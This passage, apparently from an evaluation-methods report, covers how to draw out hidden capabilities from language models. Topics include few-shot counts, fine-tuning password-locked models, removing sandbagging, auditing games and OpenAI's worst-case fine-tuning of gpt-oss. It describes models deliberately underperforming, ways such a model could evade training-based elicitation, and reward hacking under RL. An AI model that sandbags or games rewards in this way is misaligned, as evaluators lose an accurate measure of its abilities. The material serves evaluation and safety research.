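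*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models can benefit from many worked solutions. Qwen3 14B scored 66.18% on geometry problems with 16 examples and 73.07% with 128. With the same 128 examples but its written reasoning turned off, it scored 65.76%. QwQ 32B and the full DeepSeek-R1 also improved with more examples, while models without this kind of reasoning, including Llama 3.3 70B, were unstable and sometimes got worse.

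These findings conflict less than they seem to. Wang, Liang and colleagues compared one to three examples, chosen for their similarity to the question, with none. The geometry gain was measured from 16 to 128 examples, so it could occur even if 16 examples did worse than none. Chung and colleagues also found that the most similar examples gave worse results on reasoning tasks than dissimilar or unselected ones, which may explain some of the losses on AIME. A few closely matched examples might mislead a model that a hundred varied ones would help, but neither study tested the whole range of example counts on the same questions.

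The type of task probably matters too. A competition problem contains everything needed to solve it. In the review test, the model also has to know where the labellers drew the line between "Positive" and "Strongly Positive", which it can't work out by reasoning. This would explain how examples could raise DeepSeek-R1's accuracy there and lower it elsewhere.

There is little evidence on newer models. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in altered versions of everyday situations, the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 fell from a perfect score without examples to between 88 and 98% with them. R1's score had no room to rise, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, which isn't a reasoning model, also fell, from 89 to 67% on one set of rules. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) found no significant difference in OpenAI o3's performance on a mental imagery task between keeping earlier test items in the conversation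 and starting a new conversation for each item. This is only indirect evidence, because earlier items aren't the same as solved examples chosen to help.

The effect therefore persisted in at least one reasoning model updated in 2025, but none of these studies includes the leading closed models of late 2026. Examples may still harm those models, or developers may have fixed the problem, so an evaluator has to test the model both with and without examples.

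### Why the number is hard to isolate

Moving from 10 examples to 100 also changes which examples are in the prompt and what order they appear in. Some of the new examples are closer to the test question, and the full set takes up more of the prompt. Each of these differences can change the score.

A single example can change the result. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five small open models on whether one sentence follows from another. When the prompt contained one example, its label significantly affected most models, and examples in which the second sentence did follow worked best. A few examples covering every class did as well as or better than longer lists. *From Few to Many* (2025) similarly found that a small, well-chosen set could match or beat all the available examples. When examples are chosen at random, scores may therefore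 rise as examples are added partly because a longer list is more likely to include the few influential ones.

Examples can raise or lower a model's score substantially, depending on which version of the example set is used. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), Qwen2.5 32B scored 79.1% without examples. With examples, its average score ranged from 37.3% to 99.2% across five versions of the set. Gemma 4 2B scored 52.7% without examples and did worse with every version. Someone who tried only one version could have concluded that examples cut Qwen's score by more than half or that they raised it to nearly 100%.

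Choosing examples similar to the test question helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Chung and colleagues ranked examples by how closely their questions resembled each test question. The most similar examples beat the least similar ones on BANKING77, which asks models to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, but did worse than the least similar ones on geometry, number theory and detective stories. A similar message probably belongs in the same category, but two similar-looking geometry problems may need different methods. Matching the difficulty of the test questions can still help. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) gave models eight worked examples and found them slightly more useful when they were as complex as the test questions than when they were all simple.

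Choosing similar examples also risks over-assistance. In a collection of thousands of solved problems, the closest match may be nearly identical to the test question and include the answer. The evaluator should remove such matches before the run.

The order of examples can affect the score even when the prompt contains many of them. Chung and colleagues put the same examples into five random orders and measured how much the score varied. The variation stayed low on classification tasks but grew on reasoning tasks as they added examples. Arranging the examples so that the subject changed gradually improved accuracy on one maths task by up to 5.42 percentage points with 64 examples. An evaluator who didn't control the order might have attributed a gain of that size to extra examples.

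Examples also vary in length. One of Chung and colleagues' worked geometry solutions can be about 30 times as long as a BANKING77 example, so 128 of them can take up as much space as about 3,840 BANKING77 examples. If the score falls at a high count, the added examples may be lowering it, or the model may handle long prompts badly. The evaluator can check by padding the prompt that has fewer examples with irrelevant text until it is as long as the other one. Long lists of examples can also weaken a model's refusals, so a test of ability should use a helpful-only model at every count.

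### How many draws are enough?

To learn whether the number itself matters, an evaluator has to repeat each count with several independent draws of examples, in shuffled order. Suppose the scores from different draws have a standard deviation of s, and the evaluator averages D draws at each of two counts. The standard error of the difference between the averages is

SE = s × √(2/D)

If s is 8 points, which is plausible given the variation in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, five draws at each count give a standard error of about 5 points for the difference between two counts. A 5-point improvement from 10 examples to 50 could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 32 draws at each count. The evaluator can save some runs by building each longer list from a shorter one, so that the two share examples and differ mainly in length.

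Some benchmarks fix the examples, which removes random variation between runs. *EffiReason-Bench* (2025) uses one list for each count (1, 4, 8 and 12 examples) and gives the same list to every model. The results still depend on that list, so if it suits one model better than another, every repetition will have the same bias.

The average score over draws of examples shows the effect of the number of examples, but a dangerous-capability evaluation should also measure how well the model can do. Someone who wants to misuse the model can try many lists of examples and keep the best one. The evaluator should therefore choose the list that scores highest on the development set and measure its score on the test set.

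### What "five-shot" can and can't establish

Many benchmarks fix the number of examples, often at five, and report a "five-shot" score. If every tester uses the same five examples, prompt and marking program, the scores are comparable across models and over time. This helps track progress, but five may not be the best number for any of the models.

The number of examples can change a model's score considerably. In Huang and Wang's test on Amazon reviews, GPT-4o scored 68.78% with five examples, slightly below its score with none and almost 18 points below its score with 40. GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-4o with five examples but about 7 points lower with 40. A developer with an alert level of 80% would have cleared GPT-4o on the five-example result, even though it exceeded that level with 40. The same thing could happen in a test of a dangerous ability.

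An evaluator can keep the five-shot score for comparison and look for the maximum separately. The search should start with a zero-shot prompt that states the task and answer format precisely, because otherwise the first few examples may raise the score only by clarifying the instructions. The evaluator can then try 1, 5, 20, 50 and, if the prompt has room, more examples on the development set, with several draws at each count. If the score is still rising at the largest count, the result is a lower bound. In a specialised subject, the evaluator may run out of examples before running out of room in the prompt, since 128 worked solutions in virology would take experts far longer to write than 128 product reviews take to label.

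## How many demonstrations does fine-tuning need?

An evaluator can train a model on expert answers even if experts can write only a handful of good ones. The number of demonstrations needed depends on whether the model already has the ability, which the evaluator usually doesn't know. Researchers have avoided this problem by deliberately hiding an ability in a model, then counting the demonstrations needed to restore it. A single good demonstration often recovers most of the ability, while hundreds of mediocre ones may not be enough.

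### Hiding an ability behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues built models with hidden abilities because researchers know of only a few natural cases in which a model had an ability that prompting didn't show. They started with a strong model that does a task well and a weak model that does it badly. They then trained a third model, with the same base as the strong one, to give the strong model's answer when the prompt contains a password and the weak model's answer otherwise.

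The password was an ordinary instruction to read the problem carefully, placed before and after the question. In 80% of the training prompts that called for a weak answer, different text took its place, so the model had to learn that particular password and couldn't react to just any extra text.

The four main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program (a code critique) and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Each task had between about 3,700 and 15,400 problems. The strong models had about 7 billion parameters, and the weak one was usually Pythia 1B, a much smaller model. Pythia often didn't attempt the task, so Greenblatt and colleagues first trained it to imitate the strong model so that it would make at least a poor attempt.

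The locked model's score with the password sets the ceiling. An evaluator who doesn't know the password tries to reach that ceiling by other means, and the share of the hidden performance that a method recovers is

share recovered = (S_tuned − S_locked) / (S_password − S_locked)

Suppose a password-locked model scores 10% without the password and 50% with it. If fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 46%, it has recovered 36 of the 40 hidden points, or 90%. An ordinary evaluation has no equivalent of the score with the password, so the evaluator can see how much a method raised the score but not how much capability remains hidden.

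### One demonstration or several hundred

On the tasks that need long answers, training on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than 4. For code and maths, the demonstrations were GPT-4's answers. Greenblatt and colleagues used separate problems for the demonstrations, for locking the model and for measuring the result.

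With one demonstration, the model made 256, 512 or 1,024 training passes over it. With four, it made 64, 128 or 256 passes over the set. The total amount of training was therefore about the same, and only the variety of the demonstrations changed. For each task and number of demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues reported results from the number of passes that gave the best average score on the held-out problems. Choosing it this way makes the results slightly too favourable, and an evaluator should use a development set instead.

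The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a single letter is less informative than a written answer and easier to memorise. A model guessing among four options gets only 2 bits from the correct letter, and after many passes over one question it may learn only that its answer is "C". A worked solution shows many consecutive steps of competent work, each of which trains the model against answering badly. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the learning rate for the multiple-choice task was a tenth of the rate for the others.

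The multiple-choice prompts contained one example with its correct answer, but the locked model had still learned to answer badly. Few-shot prompting could therefore have missed an ability that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples recovered.

### Demonstrations from one subject

An evaluator may have good demonstrations for only part of a test. For example, a company might be willing to train a model on ordinary biology questions but not on ones about dangerous pathogens. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this by training locked models on 512 demonstrations from one domain and testing them on the others. They divided the maths problems by subject and difficulty, and the multiple-choice questions into science and technology, biology, law and business, and everything else.

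In maths, training on one domain worked as well as training on all of them. It usually did on the multiple-choice questions too, though results varied by domain. A model locked on both code and maths also improved on both after demonstrations from only one. The ability transferred even when each domain had its own password, and even with few demonstrations. However, separate passwords produced weaker locks, especially when the model distinguished the domains poorly, as with difficulty levels in maths.

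One interpretation, from Greenblatt and colleagues, is that answering correctly in general remains a more prominent pattern in the model than answering correctly in biology, so training on any correct answers strengthens the general pattern. But these models were underperforming in every domain, including the one that supplied the demonstrations, so each demonstration directly contradicted what the model had learned to do. A model that underperforms on one dangerous subject and answers honestly on all others would already behave as demonstrations from those other subjects show.

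### What more demonstrations can't repair

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model that is often wrong. The locked models did better than Llama 7B but stayed below the ceiling, however many of its answers they trained on. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its demonstrator. If the demonstrator gets 40% of problems right, a perfect imitator will too, and more demonstrations only make the imitation more accurate. The locked models probably did better than Llama 7B because they couldn't reproduce all of its errors.

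Stopping training early, before the model has learned the errors, didn't solve the problem. In a separate check, scores temporarily rose above their final level only in maths with Llama 7B as the demonstrator, and then only slightly.

Performance on code critiques stayed well below the ceiling for a different reason. The demonstrations were good reference critiques that GPT-4 had written. But further training had rewarded the strong model for coming close to those references, and it had become better at the task than a model that only copies them. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong model's own critiques as demonstrations, the locked model came very close to the ceiling. The gap therefore came from the kind of demonstrations rather than their number. An evaluator testing an unfamiliar model has no such strong model to copy from, and can't know which style of answer the model being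 tested would imitate best.

This affects real evaluations. Greenblatt and colleagues point to Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for biological, chemical and cyber abilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If the new model can do better than the old one, a low score after training on the old model's demonstrations is weaker evidence that the new model lacks the ability. The same problem arises with demonstrations from human experts once a model outperforms those experts.

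When expert hours are fixed, these results favour quality over quantity. With 64 hours, an expert could write 64 quick answers or 8 careful ones that a colleague has checked. For a long-answer task where the ability is probably latent, the 8 careful answers are the better choice. A multiple-choice test may need hundreds of demonstrations, but each takes much less time to write.

### Scoring attempts instead of writing answers

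RL needs no demonstrations, so Greenblatt and colleagues used it to test whether scores alone could unlock a model that had seen no good answers. They scored each correct attempt 1 and each incorrect attempt 0.

Their simplest procedure, called expert iteration, works in rounds:

1. The locked model makes one attempt at each of 640 problems, without the password.
2. The evaluator scores the attempts and keeps the best 64, choosing at random among ties.
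3. The model trains on those 64 answers as if they were demonstrations.
4. The improved model makes the next 640 attempts.

Fifty rounds come to 32,000 scored attempts. A second procedure had the model write two answers to each of 1,100 problems and trained it to prefer the better one, ignoring pairs with equal scores. Twelve rounds took 26,400 attempts. Both procedures recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques, as long as the weak model that the locked model imitated performed well enough to begin with.

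In maths, the locked model imitated Pythia 1B, which was so weak that correct solutions were rare, and RL worked less well. Greenblatt and colleagues also locked models to produce text from a fixed random distribution when the password was missing. RL couldn't recover the ability in these models because they made no good attempts to reward.

The starting success rate matters so much because of the selection step. The table gives the expected result of one round for three hypothetical models.

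| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Correct answers among 640 attempts | Correct share of the 64 answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 128 | 100% |
| 1% | 6.4 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.064 | 0.1% |

At a 20% success rate, the model trains almost entirely on correct answers. At 1%, most of the answers it trains on are wrong, but the share of correct ones is ten times the model's own success rate, so the model can still improve from round to round. At 0.01%, a correct answer appears about once in 16 rounds, alongside 63 wrong ones. A tester who sees no improvement after 50 rounds can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or just never happened to produce a correct answer.

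Partial credit can help because it lets the evaluator rank failed attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues found that it sped up training somewhat. But on the code task, the partial credit was a rating from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and training on it eventually made the code worse because the highest-rated answers weren't always correct.

Another remedy is to fine-tune the model on a few demonstrations of middling quality, which raises its success rate, and then use RL to take it beyond what the demonstrator could do. When Greenblatt and colleagues tried this with answers from Pythia 7B, the models often reached high scores in fewer steps than with RL alone. The best time to switch to RL was earlier than the models' scores during fine-tuning suggested.

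*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested the combination under harder conditions, with a scorer that was also unreliable. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*, one team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when instructed to. A second team had to restore its performance with ten verified answers and help from GPT-4o-mini or the even weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were maths, graduate-level science and competitive programming.

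Training on weak demonstrations stopped the model from habitually answering badly, and RL then recovered its full performance. Demonstrations alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model, as was also the case with Llama 7B's answers. RL alone almost always led to reward hacking, where the model finds ways to score well without doing the task better. Greenblatt and colleagues got further with RL alone on code, but they could check each program against reference outputs. An evaluator considering RL therefore needs to know how easily the model could hack the reward, as well as how many attempts the budget allows.

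### Harder locks

A password-locked model may be easy to unlock because the training that locked it changed very little inside it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) therefore built models with a stronger lock based on circuit breaking, a method that trains a model's internal activations. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), an ordinary lock trains only the output to change when the password is missing. Circuit breaking then trains the locked model further so that its internal representations also differ.

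Hofstätter and colleagues then compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning as ways of recovering the ability without the password. Prompting included few-shot examples and prefilling, where the evaluator writes the first words of the answer and the model continues. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both the ordinary and the circuit-broken models, but steering failed. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques generally improved results, which helps outside testers who can't train the model. Hofstätter and colleagues still recommend fine-tuning whenever possible.

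In the MMLU result, a correct solved example in the prompt left the ability hidden, but Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their model to ignore exactly that kind of prompt, so the result need not conflict with prompting's success on multiple-choice questions. A locked model's score depends on how firmly the ability was locked as well as on how strong the method is. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models are a poor test of prompting, because they made no special effort to protect them against it. The code result is more relevant to dangerous-capability tests that ask for long practical work. In that case, an evaluator who had tried only prompts and steering would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't write the code.

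### Few parameters doesn't mean few examples

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tested how few parameters training has to change for an ability to appear. It measured how much of the performance gap between the model before fine-tuning and a fully fine-tuned one closed when only a limited number of parameters could be trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap. Closing 95% took thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions. The relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve across several model families, sizes and kinds of task, including in reasoning models.

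Unlike in the password experiments, the ceiling for this gap is the model's performance after full fine-tuning, which may include ability the model learned during that training. A small run that closes half of the gap has therefore not necessarily recovered half of a hidden ability.

The number of trained parameters limits how much information fine-tuning can store in a model, but not how much data it can use to set those parameters. Fine-tuning that adjusts only ten numbers may still need thousands of examples to find the right values.

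In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91% by using RL to train just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. But the training went through all 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 scored attempts. To find a good learning rate, they also tried seven values with three runs each, or 21 runs for each update size.

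Twenty-six bytes are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do most of this maths. Some of the gain may not come from better maths. The untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K in another baseline in the same paper, which uses a different set-up. If the first set-up marked correct answers wrong because of their format, as common GSM8K scoring software has done, much of the 15-point gain could come from learning to format answers.

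The type of training also matters. With the same 13 parameters, fine-tuning on demonstrations reached 83%, and with 120 parameters it reached 84%, compared with 95% for RL. Morris and colleagues think this is because a demonstration contains many details that don't affect correctness, such as the choice of words, and the model has to learn them along with everything else. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, but that bit is only about success. RL can therefore work with a smaller change to the model, though it usually needs many more attempts to find that change.

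*Bits That Count* measured information by excess description length rather than parameter count. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, but the study found trade-offs between the amount of data and the number of trained parameters. If a run has too few trained parameters to learn what is in the data, adding examples won't help, and the evaluator should train more of the model.

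Many evaluators save money with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. LoRA is probably adequate for drawing out an ability the model already has. But if the score stops rising as demonstrations are added, the cause may be the small number of trained parameters. Evaluators can check this by training the whole model.

### Do the results hold for larger models?

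In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested single demonstrations on models about ten times the size of the original ones. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, came from Llama 3.3 70B and underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak did so only on InterCode CTF, a set of cybersecurity puzzles. A blue team had to identify the two without knowing how the red team had trained each model.

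The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring activations, and still missed Cedar. In the next phase, it could train the models on up to 16 demonstrations from a stronger model. It used one per task because it expected more to raise honest models' scores too. Training on one successful transcript from a Claude model for many passes restored Cedar's full performance on that task. The blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time to set up training for tasks that use tools. A later test showed that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on the cybersecurity puzzles by about 35 percentage points.

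Oak's password raised the score on those puzzles by only 13 points. By the earlier formula, the demonstration recovered about 270% of the hidden performance, so it must have done more than undo the lock. Cedar also scored higher after training than with its password. The score with a password measures what the locked model can do under one prompt, and fine-tuning can raise it further by improving how the model formats answers or uses its tools. So the improvement from fine-tuning doesn't measure how much a model was underperforming.

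Honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the blue team still wrongly suspected it. Part of such a gain could be chance, since the team reported whichever number of passes gave the largest improvement. But gains in honest models are less of a concern for an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do than for one who wants to catch a model cheating, so Taylor and colleagues consider removing underperformance more practical than detecting it.

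Tic-tac-toe was a case of over-assistance. After one demonstration, most models won nearly every game. Their opponent always replied with the same moves, so a model could win by copying the demonstration. The scores alone therefore couldn't show whether a single example had taught the models to play.

Training the larger models on one subject didn't always improve their scores on another. Cedar improved by 17% on the cybersecurity puzzles after training on a science question. Oak's score on a reasoning task rose by 7% after training on that task, but its score on the puzzles didn't improve. Oak underperformed only on the puzzles, so the reasoning demonstration didn't train it to stop underperforming. An evaluator can't assume that training on harmless demonstrations will reveal a dangerous ability if the model underperforms only on tests of that ability.

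Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't work either, raising none of the scores and lowering most of them. Hofstätter and colleagues had unlocked some models this way, but Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies often used training data much closer to the test. A helpful-only model may therefore still underperform on the task being evaluated.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* tested ordinary models, without the artificial locks that all the models above had. Training the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 was enough to recover substantial reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though training made them better at predicting the text of new solutions. They may have learned what careful reasoning looks like without being able to do it.

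Training only about 0.03% as many parameters also produced large gains in the 32-billion-parameter model, so its advantage didn't come simply from having more parameters to train. More likely, it already had much of the ability. That would also explain why 29 demonstrations did so little for an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, when one demonstration could unlock a locked model of that size that had been built to have the ability.

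### From artificial locks to natural failures

The experiments show that a few good demonstrations can recover an ability when the model has it and the training that hid it left it largely intact. An evaluator testing a real model doesn't know whether either condition holds. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their strong models for each task, so good answers may have been easier to elicit than they would be from an ordinary model. They consider their results more informative about deliberate underperformance than about accidental failures, where the good answer may be one of many behaviours the model has never had a particular reason to produce.

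The locks may also have been unusually fragile. On two of the four tasks, training a locked model on the weak model's answers slightly raised its score, even though those answers were no better than the ones it already gave. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that almost any training could weaken the lock.

To test whether a deeper lock would withstand fine-tuning, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits. The weak behaviour left out half of the 32 functions. Some models learned the task normally and acquired the lock afterwards, as in the main experiments, while others had the lock from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same score, but that was still a small number. If the same ratio held for large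 models, four demonstrations would become 8 to 16 and 300 would become 600 to 1,200, but nobody has shown that it does.

A model that underperforms on purpose could be a harder problem. It might do well on the demonstrated task, leaving training little to correct, but still underperform wherever it doesn't expect training. In RL, it might avoid good attempts so consistently that the evaluator never has one to reward. Taylor and colleagues describe both possibilities, and *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* says its success depends on the model being unable to tell when it is in training. A password-locked model follows a fixed rule and doesn't adapt in this way. None of these experiments tested a model that its developer had deliberately made resistant to fine-tuning.

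Each reasoning model tends to develop its own way of working through a problem, and Taylor and colleagues warn that demonstrations from a different model could disrupt it. Training might then lower the model's score. An evaluator can guard against this by always keeping the model's score from before training and by using its own best answers as demonstrations when a reliable scorer can identify them. Open-ended work such as research may have no gold-standard answers to train on and no reliable way to score attempts.

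None of the experiments covers the leading closed models of late 2026, so their counts are a better guide to where to start than to when to stop. In the invented test on software faults, the company trained its model on 200 demonstrations, and the model scored 67. The company should also have trained fresh copies on 1, 4, 16 and 64 demonstrations, repeating the small runs with different demonstrations because one unusual answer can have a large effect. If the score is already 66 with four demonstrations, the model probably had the ability and needed little help to show it. If the score is still climbing between 64 and 200 demonstrations, 67 is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

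A flat curve is harder to interpret, since the score might level off at 67 because the model can't do better or because the people who wrote the demonstrations couldn't. The company could ask its best engineers to rewrite 20 of the demonstrations and train another copy of the model on just those. If that copy scores 75, the quality of the original 200 was limiting the score.

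## How much training do developers use to test the worst case?

Anyone can further train an open-weight model (one whose parameters are published), so the company releasing it has to estimate how dangerous others could make it. OpenAI did this in August 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. Before the release, OpenAI trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested whether they reached the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

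Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this procedure malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither copy reached High.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good RL software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing power, who can collect relevant training data but can't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used the same RL system that trains its own reasoning models, which is probably better than anything most attackers have.

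The hypothetical attacker's budget is large for a model of this size. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. An attacker with a mid-seven-figure budget could therefore afford as much computing power as the original training run used, though not the research that preceded it. Wallace and colleagues don't report how much OpenAI spent on its own test runs.

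This description does not fit every possible attacker. METR, which reviewed the method for OpenAI, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the result. An attacker could start from that improved model without paying for the retraining.

OpenAI's framework also covers models that speed up AI research, but OpenAI didn't fine-tune gpt-oss for this. Wallace and colleagues thought the model was not close to High in this area. They also expected further training to add little, because the original training had already included many software and research tasks.

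### Practice tasks and held-out tests

The biology copy practised searching the web while it reasoned. Its training data included public question sets in biology and chemistry, private ones on organic chemistry and hands-on laboratory knowledge, and the browsing tasks OpenAI had used for its Deep Research product. Early experiments showed that the model trailed experts most at debugging laboratory protocols, so OpenAI built a dataset for that skill. It had o3, an earlier OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and the copy learned to find them. Wallace and colleagues point out that a novice probably couldn't assemble some of this data, which brings the result closer to an upper bound on what novices could achieve.

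The cyber copy worked in a terminal with security software installed and could browse the web. OpenAI trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. The challenges were at high-school or university level, or had no assigned level. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. To decide when to stop training, it used Cybench, a separate public set, after removing the challenges that also appeared in its other sets.

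Web access made cheating possible, because people publish solutions to these challenges. OpenAI blocked the websites that hosted these solutions, as well as pages containing a challenge's hidden text or, with a few exceptions, its name. Wallace and colleagues saw no cases of cheating through the browser.

Wallace and colleagues give only one total for their training data, the 264 challenges. They name the biology datasets but don't say how many examples came from each, so another developer couldn't tell from the paper whether it had trained its own model as much.

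### Fewer refusals or more ability?

A fine-tuned model can score higher because it has stopped refusing, because it has become better at the task, or both. The evaluator can separate the two by also testing a helpful-only version:

S_trained − S_released = (S_helpful − S_released) + (S_trained − S_helpful)

Suppose a released model scores 0% because it refuses every question, its helpful-only version scores 40%, and a copy with further training in biology scores 46%. Removing refusals accounts for 40 of the 46 points gained, and the further training accounts for only 6. This comparison is possible for gpt-oss because OpenAI tested a helpful-only version in all its experiments.

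Refusals had the largest clear effect on a set of long questions about biological threats. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%, but the score rose mostly because the model stopped refusing. The other biology tests cover ordinary laboratory work, and the released model rarely refused them.

The table combines the fine-tuned copies' final scores from Wallace and colleagues with those from the model card. The two documents report tests of slightly different versions of gpt-oss, so small differences between their scores mean little.

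| Test | Fine-tuned copy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | Above 20% | Experts: about 20% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | Between 63% and 80%, one point above o3 in the paper | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; experts' most common answers: 80% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | Below 42% | Median expert: 42% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | Below 36.4% | 80th-percentile expert: 36.4% |
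| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | 3 points below o3 | No human baseline |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | 0% | o3: 0% |

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and giving it a browsing tool. The biology training itself therefore seems to have added less. An evaluator who had only removed the refusals and added the browser would have found much of the same improvement with far less training.

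On the professional cyber challenges, the score rose by less than the margin of error. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. Browsing didn't help much either. The cyber copy didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%.

Most of the model's failures came from wasting time on long-running commands, misusing its tools, guessing answers too early or abandoning promising approaches, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general agent skills, and training it on 264 more puzzles didn't fix these problems.

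### What extra effort did not buy

Protocol debugging scores stayed below the expert level even though OpenAI had created training data for the task. This is stronger evidence of a real limit than the same scores without such training. Because o3 had inserted the errors in the data, OpenAI knew the correct answers even when o3 couldn't have found the errors itself, so the copy didn't have to imitate a weak demonstrator. But the copy was trained only on the kinds of mistakes that o3 generated, and mistakes in a real laboratory may be harder to spot.

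Majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, improved o1-preview's results in Nori and colleagues' medical tests. It didn't help gpt-oss on the one biology test for which Wallace and colleagues show results, a set of multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge. Voting helps only on questions where the model tends to be right. On a question with two options, a vote among three independent answers raises a 60% chance of being right to 64.8%, but lowers a 40% chance to 35.2%. Across a whole test, the gains on some questions can cancel the losses on others.

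In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. Fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 didn't help, and neither did having gpt-oss reword those solutions in case another model's style was the problem. Letting the model propose several actions at each step and choose the best produced only minor gains.

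An attacker can also simply keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts this would take with the formula

pass@k = 100 × [1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)]

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in k attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how much repeated attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower value means a model that has failed once is likely to fail again in the same way. With p at 5%, for example, reaching a pass@k of 75% takes about 27 attempts if α is 1 and about 730 if α is 0.5.

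For the professional challenges, they estimated that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts. They call this a naive estimate, and it depends on the fitted curve continuing in the same way. An attacker searching open-source code for faults on a private computer might be able to tolerate that many failures, but someone attacking a live network would risk being noticed.

Better general training may still produce larger gains. TechInformed reported that OpenAI's results on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in a few months. These were different models from gpt-oss, so the increase doesn't measure how much further the cyber copy of gpt-oss could have improved. But scores on this kind of test can rise quickly, so a worst-case estimate made with August 2025 methods may not hold for an attacker who has later ones.

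Wallace and colleagues list other ways they may have underestimated the model. Their scaffolds were simple, and the cyber training included no previously unknown faults in real software. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, and an attacker could train the model on that material. One comparison suggests this might not help much. OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general ability, was originally trained on about twice as much biology data, yet it did no better on biology tests after the same training to stop refusals.

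### Rival models without the same training

OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would give attackers anything they couldn't already download. It compared its fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but didn't fine-tune those models or give them the same tools.

Fine-tuning gpt-oss but not its rivals makes some conclusions safer and others weaker. If a rival matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss without that training, attackers already have a model at least that capable, and training would probably make it more capable. This happened on the multiple-choice laboratory questions, where Kimi K2 was comparable, and on the long questions about biological threats, where all three rivals were within the margin of error.

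If the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores higher than its rivals, however, the reason could be the model or the training. Suppose it scores 46% and a rival that wasn't fine-tuned scores 44%. If the same training would add 6 points to the rival's score, the rival would reach 50% and beat gpt-oss. OpenAI couldn't check this without fine-tuning every rival, which Wallace and colleagues say they didn't have the capacity to do.

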